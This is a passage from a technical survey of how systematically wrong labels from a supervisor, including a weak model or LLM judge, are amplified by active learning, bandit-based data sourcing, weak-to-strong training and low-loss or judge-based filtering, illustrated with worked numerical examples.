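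With 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels flipped, leaving the group out gave an equal or smaller average gap in six of the eight combinations of dataset and group. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest difference was for unmarried people in the Adult data, where leaving them out narrowed the gap by 0.13.

Biased labels did the most damage where the other features revealed a person's group. A learner can reproduce errors specific to women only if its inputs indicate, directly or indirectly, who is a woman. On two datasets where the features gave only weak clues to group, even flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference to the gap.

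These results show that collecting more labels for a neglected group is a poor remedy if the supervisor mislabels that group, though they don't show that neglecting it is a good policy.

### Stopping and choosing a model on the same labels

A team deciding whether its classifier is good enough can be misled if it scores the classifier on the labels it already has. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* describes an expert who wants to know whether a larger labelling project is worth paying for. Uncertainty sampling produced a better classifier than training on the same number of random documents, but the classifier's estimated performance was lower than its true performance and fell as the expert labelled more. The estimates suffered from sampling bias because the chosen documents were harder than average. When the expert instead began with documents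 found by a keyword search, the early estimates were too optimistic.

A random test set fixes this problem but doesn't correct the supervisor's errors. With fair active learning on the income data, the observed gap in true positive rates closed at around 80 labels. Someone who stopped there would have left women further behind on the target labels than at the start. The two problems can also offset each other, because unusually hard test examples lower the score and mistakes the model shares with the supervisor raise it. A plausible score is therefore no evidence that either problem is absent.

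Requiring the learner to pass a fairness test on the observed labels doesn't solve this either. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that a learner that satisfies equalized odds on the observed labels also has equal true positive rates on the target labels if the supervisor's error rates are the same for every group. When the error rates differ, the learner can pass the test and still be unfair on the target labels.

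For example, suppose a learner predicts "yes" for 60% of the people the supervisor labels "yes" and 10% of those labelled "no", in both groups, so it passes the test. Among the men, whose labels are correct, it finds 60% of those who should get a "yes". Thirty women should get a "yes", but only 10 of them are labelled correctly, and the learner finds 6 of those. If it can't distinguish the other 20, who are wrongly labelled "no", from everyone else with that label, it finds only 2 of them, for a total of 8 out of 30, or 27%.

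A team without better labels can still calculate how much label bias would overturn its conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for tools that predict reoffending but are trained on arrest records. On two criminal justice datasets, even a small bias in the labels could cast doubt on the original conclusions. The formula above gives a rough version of this check. If women appear to lead by 5 points and the men's labels are correct, the true ranking reverses once the learner shares the supervisor's mistakes on more than 5% of the women. Finding out whether the bias is really that large requires an audit with independent labels.

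A disparity can stay hidden even if every available label is right. A lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 60 out of 100 men and 60 out of 100 women would repay. The lender accepts 60 men, of whom 54 repay, and 10 women, of whom 9 repay. The repayment rate among accepted people is 90% in both groups, but the lender has turned away 51 creditworthy women and only 6 creditworthy men. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a policy trained to reduce disparity among accepted people can learn to mask the true disparity. Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions may not help, because the model's errors can amplify the bias.

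### Attempts to allow for biased labels

Later methods for fair selection have often refined how the group is chosen while still relying on the supervisor's labels. *Falcon* (2024) uses a bandit algorithm to choose which group to query. If the learner accepts too few women, Falcon queries a woman and adds her to the training set only if her label is positive. If the supervisor wrongly rejects women, this rule happens to discard wrong labels, along with many correct ones. If the supervisor wrongly accepts women, it would keep the wrong labels and discard correct ones.

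Other researchers address biased labels directly, but mainly by selecting from existing labels, so their methods don't determine which new ones to buy. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) criticizes an earlier adaptive method for neglecting label bias. It builds on confident learning, which uses a model's predicted probabilities to find labels that are probably wrong. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) also removes suspect labels before training. Like Rehbein and Ruppenhofer's filter, this approach has trouble with consistent bias.

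*Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) judges training examples partly by the predictions of pretrained models that were not trained on the task's labels. In image classification, this helped it select examples less affected by label bias. The approach works only if the pretrained models don't share the supervisor's bias, which is hard to confirm without some target labels. Those labels are often unavailable or expensive where label bias matters most. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) still describes mitigation without them as an unmet need.

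## Bandit algorithms that buy data where the supervisor looks reliable

Adaptive sampling buys labels for the group where the learner seems to do worst. Other methods use a bandit algorithm to buy data where the supervisor's labels look most useful. If usefulness is measured partly by the supervisor's confidence, such a method can end up buying examples that the supervisor labels confidently but incorrectly.

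### Data sources as bandit arms

Suppose a developer can buy product reviews from several websites and wants to spend most of the budget on the best one. Each website is an arm of the bandit, and the reward is some score for the quality of each batch. Always buying from the website with the highest average so far is risky, because one unlucky batch could rule out the best website for good. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty. In a run of $T$ rounds it buys from the source $s$ with the highest value of

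$$\bar r(s) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(s)}},$$

where $\bar r(s)$ is the average reward from $s$ so far and $n(s)$ is the number of batches bought from it. In a run of 1,000 rounds, a source that has averaged 0.6 over 100 batches gets a value of 0.6 + 0.37 = 0.97. One that has averaged 0.5 over 25 batches gets 0.5 + 0.74 = 1.24, so the rule buys from it next. The bonus shrinks as batches accumulate, and in the long run the rule buys mostly from the source with the highest average reward.

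### How a weaker model can teach a stronger one

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) uses UCB to choose data for weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model trains on pseudo-labels from a weaker one. Burns and colleagues proposed this set-up in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The stronger model often becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

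Shin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the stronger model can learn. Suppose the weak model judges reviews by plain words such as "awful" and "wonderful" but can't recognize sarcasm. The table shows four negative reviews of a phone charger.

| Review | Patterns | Weak model's label |
|---|---|---|
| "Awful." | easy only | negative, confident |
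| "It lasted a whole week!" | hard only | a guess |
| "It lasted a whole week! Awful." | easy and hard | negative, confident |
| "It lasted a whole week! Wonderful." | hard, with a misleading word | positive, confident |

An overlap example contains both patterns, like the review that combines sarcasm with "awful", and a source's overlap density is the share of its examples that are of this kind. The weak model labels this review correctly because of the plain word. The strong model also detects the sarcasm, learns that it goes with a negative label, and can then classify sarcastic reviews that contain no plain words. Reviews with only the easy pattern contain no sarcasm to learn from, and the weak model's guesses are too unreliable on reviews with only the hard pattern. This scheme does not cover the sarcastic review with "wonderful".

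Nobody knows in advance which examples overlap, so Shin and colleagues detect them in two steps. They first sort the examples by the weak model's confidence, measured as its highest class probability, and look for a point where the distribution of scores changes. Examples below that point count as hard only. They then compare each remaining example with the hard-only ones, using the inner product of their features or, for language models, the cosine similarity of the network's last-layer activations. An example that closely resembles at least one hard-only example counts as overlapping, and the rest count as easy only.

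To test the idea, the researchers used labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to train only a linear classifier on top of Llama3 8B, which has eight billion. Across 19 datasets, the detector classed between 13% and 77% of the examples as overlap. As the share of detected overlap in the training data rose from zero to 100%, the larger model's accuracy generally rose too, though on some datasets it stayed close to or below the smaller model's. The detector therefore seems to find useful examples in ordinary data.

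### What the bandit experiments and the guarantee cover

In the bandit version, each data source is an arm, and the reward is the share of a batch that the detector classifies as overlap. Shin and colleagues split each dataset into two sources with overlap densities of 90% and 10%, ran UCB for 25 rounds, and compared it with choosing a source at random. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the strong model performed better with data chosen by UCB on Amazon reviews and DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues. They did not expect gains on every dataset, because some contain little overlap and the detector can be noisy.

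If every batch measured exactly 90% or 10%, the rule would take 21 of its 25 batches from the 90% source, raising the average overlap density from 50% to 77%. The experiment shows that UCB can find the source the detector rates higher, and that this source can help the learner. But Shin and colleagues used the same detector to build the two sources, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the detector ranks them wrongly.

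Shin and colleagues knew the true overlap in a simulation with five sources, whose overlap densities ranged from 5% to 80%, and UCB increasingly bought from the source with the highest density. However, the weak model in that simulation had no access to the hard pattern, so on hard-only examples it was right about half the time and made no consistent mistakes that a model trained on its labels could learn.

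They also prove a bound on how far the algorithm falls short of always buying from the best source. With $K$ sources, and after $t$ of $T$ rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}[o^* - \bar o_t] \le C\sqrt{\frac{K\ln T}{t}},$$

where $o^*$ is the highest overlap density of any source, $\bar o_t$ is the average density collected so far and $C$ is a constant. With two sources and 25 rounds, the square root is about 0.5 even before multiplying by the constant, so the guarantee matters mainly in longer runs.

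The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. It takes that expected value to be the source's true overlap density. But suppose the detector recognizes a share $h$ of the true overlap examples and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the others. A source with true density $o$ then has an expected measurement of

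$$m = h\,o + f\,(1-o) = f + (h-f)\,o.$$

If $h$ and $f$ are the same for every source and $h$ is larger than $f$, the source with the most overlap still has the highest measured density. The measured differences between sources shrink, however, so the algorithm needs more batches to detect them, much as it would with random label errors. If $f$ varies between sources, the ranking can reverse, and the bound then describes how quickly the algorithm settles on the source with the highest measured density, which may not be the one with the most overlap.

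The supporting theory also doesn't cover cases where the weak model is confidently wrong. In the proof that the detector works, the weak model gives every hard-only example a probability of exactly one half, so low confidence identifies these examples perfectly. Shin and colleagues did simulate a faulty detector that let some examples of the wrong type into the training set. Easy examples did little damage until they made up about 30% of the set, while hard examples with random labels did much more. Random labels are still right about half the time, though, so the learner does not pick up a consistent mistake from them.

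### A source that looks better because its labels are worse

The sarcastic review with "wonderful" passes both steps of the detector because the weak model is confident about it and its sarcasm makes it resemble the hard-only reviews. The detector therefore counts it as overlap, although its label is wrong.

Suppose half the reviews on website A are true overlap examples and the other half are easy. On website B, 30% are true overlap, 40% are sarcastic reviews with misleading praise, and 30% are easy. The detector correctly measures A's overlap density as 50% but overestimates B's as 70%, so UCB ends up choosing B more often. The table shows what the developer buys if every batch matches these shares exactly.

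| How the developer chooses | Share of batches from B | Sarcastic reviews with correct labels | Sarcastic reviews with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| UCB, 25 rounds | 64% | 37% | 26% |
| UCB, 1,000 rounds | 87% | 33% | 35% |
| UCB, 10,000 rounds | 97% | 31% | 39% |

The last two columns are shares of all the reviews bought. Suppose the strong model judges a sarcastic review without plain words by whichever label is more common among the sarcastic reviews in its training data. It correctly learns that sarcasm means a negative review when the data is chosen at random, but it learns the opposite once B supplies more than five-sixths of the data. This mistake is amplification, because random choice would have produced a better model. The errors on sarcastic reviews with "wonderful" are more likely to be inheritance, since those reviews have wrong labels however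 the developer chooses the data.

Buying from B increases the number of wrong labels and reduces the number of useful ones, so it cannot make up for a higher exposure ratio with extra correct labels, as uncertainty sampling can.

More exploration doesn't fix this either. It makes the estimate for B more precise, but the estimate converges to 70%, so the rule settles on the wrong source. In the 25-round run, the exploration bonus limits the damage by sending more than a third of the purchases to A. In general, if no source's measured density is off by more than $\beta$, the source with the highest measured density has a true density at most $2\beta$ below the best, and additional rounds don't reduce that gap.

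Real weak models may well make such errors, because they often rely on cues that usually go with the right answer. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives the example of pictures in which most cows appear in pastures and most camels in deserts. A model that relies on the background could be confidently wrong about a cow in a desert.

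Liu and colleagues analyse a regression version of this problem, in which a small share of the examples belongs to a minority group, such as animals against unusual backgrounds. If the weak model's training data and the unlabelled pool have the same minority share, the strong model always outperforms its supervisor given enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, the strong model's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear even with unlimited pseudo-labels. A bandit that switches data sources can change the minority share, and therefore this advantage, even if the weak model stays the same.

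Selecting by confidence can also help. After the usual weak-to-strong training, Liu and colleagues retrained the strong model on the examples it was most confident about. Across ten pairs of models, this consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training when the two minority shares were far apart. The strong model may represent the animal and the background more separately than the weak model does, so its confidence may contain information that the weak model's lacks.

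### Choosing among selection rules by measured accuracy

A bandit can also choose between selection rules. *Active Learning by Learning* (Hsu and Lin, 2015) uses four as arms: random selection, uncertainty sampling and two rules that also consider how representative an example is. A rule that works well early may work badly later, so the paper uses the bandit algorithm EXP4.P, which doesn't assume that an arm's average reward stays the same. In each round, the algorithm draws a rule at random, favouring those that have done well, and that rule chooses an example. The algorithm then computes a reward and updates the weight of every rule that would have suggested the same example.

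The reward is an estimate of the learner's accuracy that uses importance weights. Write $n$ for the number of examples in the pool, $x_t$ for the example chosen in round $t$, $y_t$ for its observed label, and $q_t$ for the probability with which the algorithm chose it. After $\tau$ rounds, the estimated accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{n\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{f(x_t)=y_t\}}{q_t}.$$

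Random selection draws from the whole pool, including examples that already have labels, so every example has some chance of being chosen. For a fixed classifier, this makes the estimate an unbiased measure of accuracy on the whole pool's labels. But the learner is not fixed. It trains on many of the labels used to score it, which could make the estimate too high. In the two cases Hsu and Lin plotted, the estimate still tracked test accuracy fairly well, whereas unweighted training accuracy was too high in one of them when there were few labels.

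Hsu and Lin tested the method on six small datasets at seven budgets each, for 42 comparisons. It statistically tied with the best of the four rules in 37 of them, won three and lost two. It beat the worst of the four in 25 and never lost to it. A developer who doesn't know which rule suits a dataset can therefore do nearly as well as one who does, at least when the labels are correct, which is the only case Hsu and Lin tested.

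With a flawed supervisor, importance weights correct the mix of examples but not the labels. Kimura and Hino (2024) state in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that the correction assumes any given example has the same distribution of labels in training as in testing. This assumption fails if the model is trained on the supervisor's flawed labels but tested against the target labels.

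Suppose the supervisor consistently mislabels 10% of the pool. One selection rule produces a learner that copies all of these mistakes and predicts the target label on 85% of the pool. Another rule happens to query few of the mislabelled examples, and its learner predicts the target label on all of them and on 88% of the pool overall. The bandit measures agreement with the supervisor, which is 95% for the first learner and 78% for the second. It therefore favours the first rule by 17 points, even though that rule's learner is three points less accurate.

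### Why averages from adaptive samples run low

A bandit's averages can be wrong even if every reward is accurate. Suppose two sources each produce a good batch half the time. The developer buys one batch from each, then a third from whichever did better, or from the first source if they tie.

| Source 1's first batch | Source 2's first batch | Third batch comes from | Source 1's expected average |
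|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | source 1 | 0.75 |
| good | bad | source 1 | 0.75 |
| bad | good | source 2 | 0 |
| bad | bad | source 1 | 0.25 |

All four cases are equally likely, so the expected value of source 1's average is 0.4375, below its true mean of 0.5. If source 1 starts well, the developer buys from it again, and the new batch pulls its average back towards 0.5. If it starts badly, the developer may never buy from it again, in which case its average stays low.

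*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that an option's average is biased downward if the selection rule meets two conditions. First, other things being equal, a higher average must never make the rule less likely to choose an option. Second, when the rule passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. UCB meets both conditions. The result applies to any one option fixed in advance. The option that finishes with the highest average will probably look better than it is, which is known as the winner's curse.

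The bias can be large in small samples. In simulations with two options and eight measurements in total, a form of UCB produced averages 0.26 too low, where single measurements had a standard deviation of 1. Nie and colleagues compare several corrections:

- Taking a second measurement each time, and using only the second ones for the estimate, removes the bias. For the same total number of measurements, it raised the mean squared error by 8%.
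- Fitting a statistical model that allows for how the rule made its choices left only 6% of the bias and lowered the mean squared error by 14%. This requires knowing the selection rule and adding some randomness to it.
- Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its selection probability also removes the bias, but in a similar test with a different bandit rule it nearly tripled the mean squared error.

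For websites A and B this bias would be small, because each batch contains many reviews and the exploration bonus is far larger than the noise in a batch. Correcting it would bring the estimates closer to what the detector reports, 50% for A and 70% for B. B's figure would still be wrong, because 40% of its reviews have confident wrong labels.

### Bandits whose feedback is biased

Some bandit algorithms allow for biased feedback. They aim for sublinear regret, which means that the average loss per round from not always choosing the best arm shrinks to zero. In *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025) point out that this is impossible without some assumption linking the feedback to the true reward. If B's reviews really were 70% overlap, the detector would report the same figures, so no algorithm that sees only those figures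 can tell the two situations apart.

Faw and colleagues study hiring committees that favour candidates who resemble their members. Each new employee joins the committee, so the more often it hires from a group, the better that group looks. In a simple version, the observed reward is the true reward multiplied by the group's share of past hires. A group with a true reward of 0.4 and 70% of the hires has an observed reward of 0.28, while one with a true reward of 0.6 and 30% of the hires has 0.18. UCB can then keep choosing the worse group, which increases its apparent advantage. The remedy is to hire from every group in turn and drop a group only once it is clearly behind. Equal hiring brings the multipliers closer together, so the observed rewards better reflect the true difference. Buying equally from A and B would not help in the same way, because B's inflated score doesn't depend on how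 often the developer buys from it.

If the bias depends on a known attribute, an algorithm may be able to estimate it and subtract it. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, show how to do this when the true reward is a linear function of an action's features and the evaluation is biased according to a sensitive attribute. In the worst case, regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ instead of the usual $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. (*Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, by Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), takes up biased feedback in the form of comparisons between pairs.)

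Small differences in how the bias works can determine whether learning is possible. Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, consider a website that uses ratings to choose what to show users, and where earlier ratings influence later ones. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a user truly likes an item and $\rho$ the share of positive ratings so far. In one model, the chance of a positive rating is a fixed mixture such as $0.7\,\theta + 0.3\,\rho$. The share of positive ratings then converges to $\theta$, and a variant of UCB achieves sublinear regret.

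In their other model, the influence of earlier ratings grows with their number $n$, and the chance of a positive rating is

$$\frac{m\theta + n\rho}{m+n},$$

where $m$ is the weight users give to their own experience. Early ratings can now determine the outcome. If $m = 2$ and half of users truly like the item, the long-run share of positive ratings is equally likely to end up anywhere between zero and 100%. Tang and Ho prove that no bandit algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in this model, even with unlimited ratings. In a simplified example, the website gets around this by hiding the earlier ratings from a small share of users, whose feedback then reflects their own experience.

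## Curricula that favour examples the labels already fit

A developer who already has a large set of labels, some of them wrong, can still choose which ones to train on. The usual approach is a curriculum that favours examples whose labels the learner fits easily. The measure of fit is the loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the learner gives the observed label. A label with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. These curricula are good at removing scattered mistakes, but they can also remove correct labels if the supervisor keeps making the same mistake or if the correct labels belong to a rare class.

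### Why a low loss suggests a correct label

A large neural network can eventually memorize every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, but it fits regular patterns first. If hundreds of complaints about houses are labelled "mortgage", a single rule covers them all. If a clerk accidentally files another such complaint under "vehicle loan", the network has to memorize that example separately, so the loss on it stays high until late in training.

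Self-paced learning uses this difference. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, credit the basic version to Kumar and co-workers. Each example $i$ has a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1, and training chooses the weights and the network's parameters $w$ together to minimize

$$\sum_i v_i\,\big(\ell_i(w) - \lambda\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss and $\lambda$ is a threshold. For fixed parameters, the best weight is 1 if the loss is below $\lambda$ and 0 if it is above. Training therefore alternates between picking the low-loss examples and fitting the network to them, and raising $\lambda$ gradually lets in harder ones. MentorNet can replace the fixed threshold with a second network that computes each weight from the example's loss, its label and the stage of training. To learn those weights from data, it needs a small set of examples whose labels someone has checked.

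*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. This exchange is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own selection mistakes. Over the first ten passes through the data, the share of examples kept falls from 100% to the share of labels that are correct, which Han and colleagues assume is known. The table gives their test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

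| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Low-loss selection, one network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all other classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, all moved to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

The results depend heavily on how many examples the rule discards. On handwritten digits with 45% of labels moved to one other class, accuracy was 87.6% when the rule discarded 45% of the examples, 97.9% when it discarded about 56%, and 69.5% when it discarded 67.5%.

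### When the wrong label is the regular one

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) explains when low loss reliably indicates a correct label. Suppose the supervisor's error rates depend only on an example's class. With unlimited data, the best-fitting network gives each label a probability equal to its share of the labels in that class. If 40% of each class's examples are mislabelled as the next class, correct labels have a loss of $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ and wrong ones a loss of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$. If 60% are mislabelled this way, wrong labels have the lower loss, so low-loss selection picks them out. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, wrong labels could have lower losses than correct ones once half of a class's examples were mislabelled as another class.

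*LiLAW* (2025) points out that with more than two classes, the correct label can be the most common one even if most labels are wrong, provided the mistakes are spread over many classes. When Gui and colleagues redrew 70% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, about 63% of all labels were wrong, but 85% of those that Co-teaching kept were correct. When they instead moved 40% of the labels to the next class, only 81% of the kept labels were correct although there were fewer errors, because each class's errors all went to one other class.

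Suppose the bank's clerk receives 900 ordinary complaints, 300 in each category, and mislabels 10% of them at random. The clerk also has a blind spot for refinanced student loans, and files 80 of the 100 complaints about them under "mortgage" and the other 20 correctly. Overall, 17% of the labels are wrong, so the developer keeps the 83% of examples with the lowest loss. The table assumes that the network has learned the patterns in the labels but has not yet memorized individual ones.

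| Complaints | Number | Probability of observed label | Loss | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct label | 810 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 810 |
| Refinanced loan, wrong label | 80 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 20 |
| Refinanced loan, correct label | 20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Ordinary, wrong label | 90 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |

Selection lowers the overall error rate in the training data from 17% to 2.4%, which makes it seem to work very well, but it raises the error rate among refinanced loans from 80% to 100%.

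A learner that predicts the more common label would have mislabelled the refinanced loans anyway, so most of this damage comes from the labels. But before selection, the network gave "student loan" a probability of 20% on these complaints, which might have prompted someone to check them. After training only on the kept examples, it would be almost certain of the wrong label.

Selection can also amplify the clerk's errors. Suppose the clerk gets the 20 complaints right because they all name a university. A network trained on everything could eventually learn this exception, but low-loss selection discards the 20 complaints before the network learns from them. The network then gets complaints of this kind wrong too.

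Confident learning, which uses a model's predicted probabilities to find label errors, has the same weakness. It sets a threshold for each class by averaging the probability of that class over the examples with that label, using a model that did not train on them. It flags an example if the probability of a class other than its label exceeds that class's threshold. In the bank's data, the threshold for "student loan" is about 0.78. The 80 misfiled complaints have a probability of only 0.20 for that class, so the method flags none of them. The 20 correctly labelled complaints have a probability of 0.80 for "mortgage", just below that class's threshold of about 0.81, so they are not flagged either. If the model gave them 0.85 instead, the method would flag all 20 as errors.

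### Tests with human labels and rare classes

People's labelling mistakes are more regular than the random errors used in many simulations. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR training pictures. The hardest version of CIFAR-10 uses a wrong label whenever any of three workers gave one, so 40% of its labels are wrong. Ordinary training on this version reached 77.7% accuracy, nine points less than with artificial errors that confused the same classes at the same rates. The networks also memorized the human errors more easily, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people's tendency to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures.

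Co-teaching still helped, reaching 83.8% accuracy on the hardest version of CIFAR-10 and 60.4% on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training reached 55.5%. But for pine trees, shrews and streetcars in CIFAR-100, the workers' most common label was wrong. The average gain could hide losses on these classes, because each makes up only 1% of the test pictures. Even if accuracy on all three fell to zero, the average would drop by at most three points.

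More recent results are less favourable. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on seven sets of medical images. The table shows some of the accuracy figures for ordinary training and Co-teaching, averaged over three runs. "Stopped early" refers to the network at the point in training where it agreed best with a validation set that also contained wrong labels.

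| Images | Source of wrong labels | Ordinary, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Co-teaching, full training | Co-teaching, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, classes of similar size | simulated, 20% | 86.0% | 93.4% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Bowel tissue, classes of similar size | simulated, 50% | 56.5% | 76.3% | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| Skin lesions, some classes rare | simulated, 20% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 73.1% | 74.0% |
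| Skin lesions, some classes rare | simulated, 50% | 55.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Retinas, some classes rare | community health workers | 46.4% | 59.4% | 38.3% | 36.9% |
| Chest X-rays, some classes rare | automatic reading of radiology reports | 37.1% | 34.3% | 35.3% | 35.8% |

After full training, Co-teaching is ahead in three of the six rows. With early stopping, its only clear lead is on bowel tissue with 50% wrong labels. Its small lead on chest X-rays is within the variation between runs. Early stopping also takes advantage of models learning regular patterns before exceptions, but it doesn't discard any examples.

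On the skin lesions with 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching soon discarded every correctly labelled image from two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. This probably happened because the network had not yet learned the rare classes, so their correct labels had losses as high as those of wrong labels. Systematic error is probably not the cause, because in this simulation an image's appearance affects which wrong label it gets, but not how likely it is to get one.

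Ma and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by removing images from the bowel-tissue classes until the largest had a hundred times as many as the smallest. With 20% wrong labels and full training, Co-teaching still did better than ordinary training overall, by 87.6% to 82.5%, but it did worse on the rare classes. When the classes were of similar size, it had done better in every class. This is good evidence of amplification on rare classes. A random subset of the same size would be the strictest comparison, but it would have kept most of the correct labels in each class.

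On the retinal images, Co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe grades of diabetic eye disease. The rarity of those grades and the health workers' errors could each explain this, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Some of the harm is avoidable, though. Ma and colleagues improved DISC, a related method that also relabels some of the examples it rejects, from 45.2% to 57.2% on these images by giving each class its own threshold and making two changes to the training loss.

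Other recent work identifies problems with loss as a signal:

- It is less useful later in training. In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, a 2025 paper on training with wrong labels, one loss threshold found 41% of the correct labels after 10 passes through the data but only 18% after 60.
- Selecting within each batch assumes that every batch has the same share of wrong labels, as *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) points out. A rule that always keeps 80% will discard correct labels from a batch with 10% errors and keep wrong ones in a batch with 30%.
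- Simulated errors can differ from human ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* compared two ways of simulating errors with people's actual disagreements and found that the gap between them widened as the error rate rose.

### Comparing the loss with a reference model's

Low-loss selection also spends time on examples that the network has already learned. Selecting high-loss examples avoids this but finds mostly wrong labels, as Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, confirmed in controlled experiments. Their alternative, reducible-holdout-loss selection, first trains a reference model on a separate set of labelled data. It then trains the main network on the examples with the highest value of

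$$\text{loss under the current network} - \text{loss under the reference model}.$$

An example the network has already learned scores low because the first term is small. A random labelling mistake also scores low, because the reference model can't predict it, which makes the second term large. The highest scores go to examples that the network hasn't learned yet but that can be predicted from other data.

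Mindermann and colleagues tested this on Clothing-1M, a set of one million web images with an estimated 38% of labels wrong. Their method reached the target accuracy in one-eighteenth as many training steps as random ordering, and its final accuracy was two percentage points higher. They trained the reference model on a tenth of the same flawed data, and it was only 62% accurate, so the method does not require a good reference model.

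A systematic mistake is predictable, so a reference model trained on the same supervisor's labels will make it too. The scores therefore depend on who labelled the reference model's data. Early in training, the bank's network might give refinanced loans a probability of 0.5 for "mortgage" and 0.4 for "student loan".

| Reference model's training labels | Its probabilities for "mortgage" and "student loan" | Score of wrong label, "mortgage" | Score of correct label, "student loan" |
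|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.47 | −0.69 |
| A more reliable expert's | 0.05 and 0.90 | −2.30 | 0.81 |

The rule puts the misfiled complaints ahead of the correctly filed ones when it uses the clerk's labels, and behind them when it uses the expert's.

### Filtering training data with a judge model

Developers of language models can filter training data by a judge's scores instead of by loss. The judge is a language model that reads each question and grades its answer, perhaps from 1 to 5, and the developer keeps the answers with high grades. If the judge did not learn from these answers, it can catch a mistake that is common among them, which low-loss selection can't. But it will also give high grades to answers that repeat its own misconceptions.

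Selecting examples with a judge can do more harm than low-loss selection, because the judge can reject correct answers even when they are the majority. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers concern a point the judge gets wrong, and 80 of those 100 are correct. Of the other 900 answers, 810 are correct. The judge passes 95% of the answers it rates as correct and 10% of those it rates as incorrect.

| Answers | Wrong before filtering | Wrong after filtering |
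|---|---|---|
| Point on which the judge is mistaken | 20 of 100 (20%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| Everything else | 90 of 900 (10%) | 9 of about 779 (1%) |
| All answers | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 28 of about 806 (3.5%) |

The filter removes about two-thirds of the overall error rate. But on the disputed point, a learner that adopts the more common answer would have been right with randomly chosen data and is now wrong, which is amplification. If the same judge grades the finished model, it will mark the wrong answer as correct and conceal the problem. (A curriculum built from a model's own votes has a similar weakness.)

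### How much a second network or judge helps

A natural remedy is to add a second judge and keep only the answers that both accept. If the judges pass shares $a$ and $b$ of the wrong answers, and their mistakes have correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

If two judges each pass 20% of wrong answers, both pass 4% of them when their mistakes are unrelated, 12% when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, and 20% when they make the same mistakes.

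When people make different errors, keeping only the examples they agree on can remove most of the wrong labels, as the crd labels from Wei and colleagues show. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 picture, and about 18% of the labels in each of the three sets are wrong. The published figures imply that all three workers were right on 59.8% of the pictures and agreed on the same wrong label for about 0.5%. Keeping only the unanimous pictures would therefore cut the error rate to 0.8%, but it would discard four pictures in ten. Unanimous mistakes were about seventy times as common as they would be if the workers erred independently and chose evenly among the nine wrong classes. They can be more common on other tasks. Every worker who answered was wrong on 3% of the news items of Totakura and colleagues.

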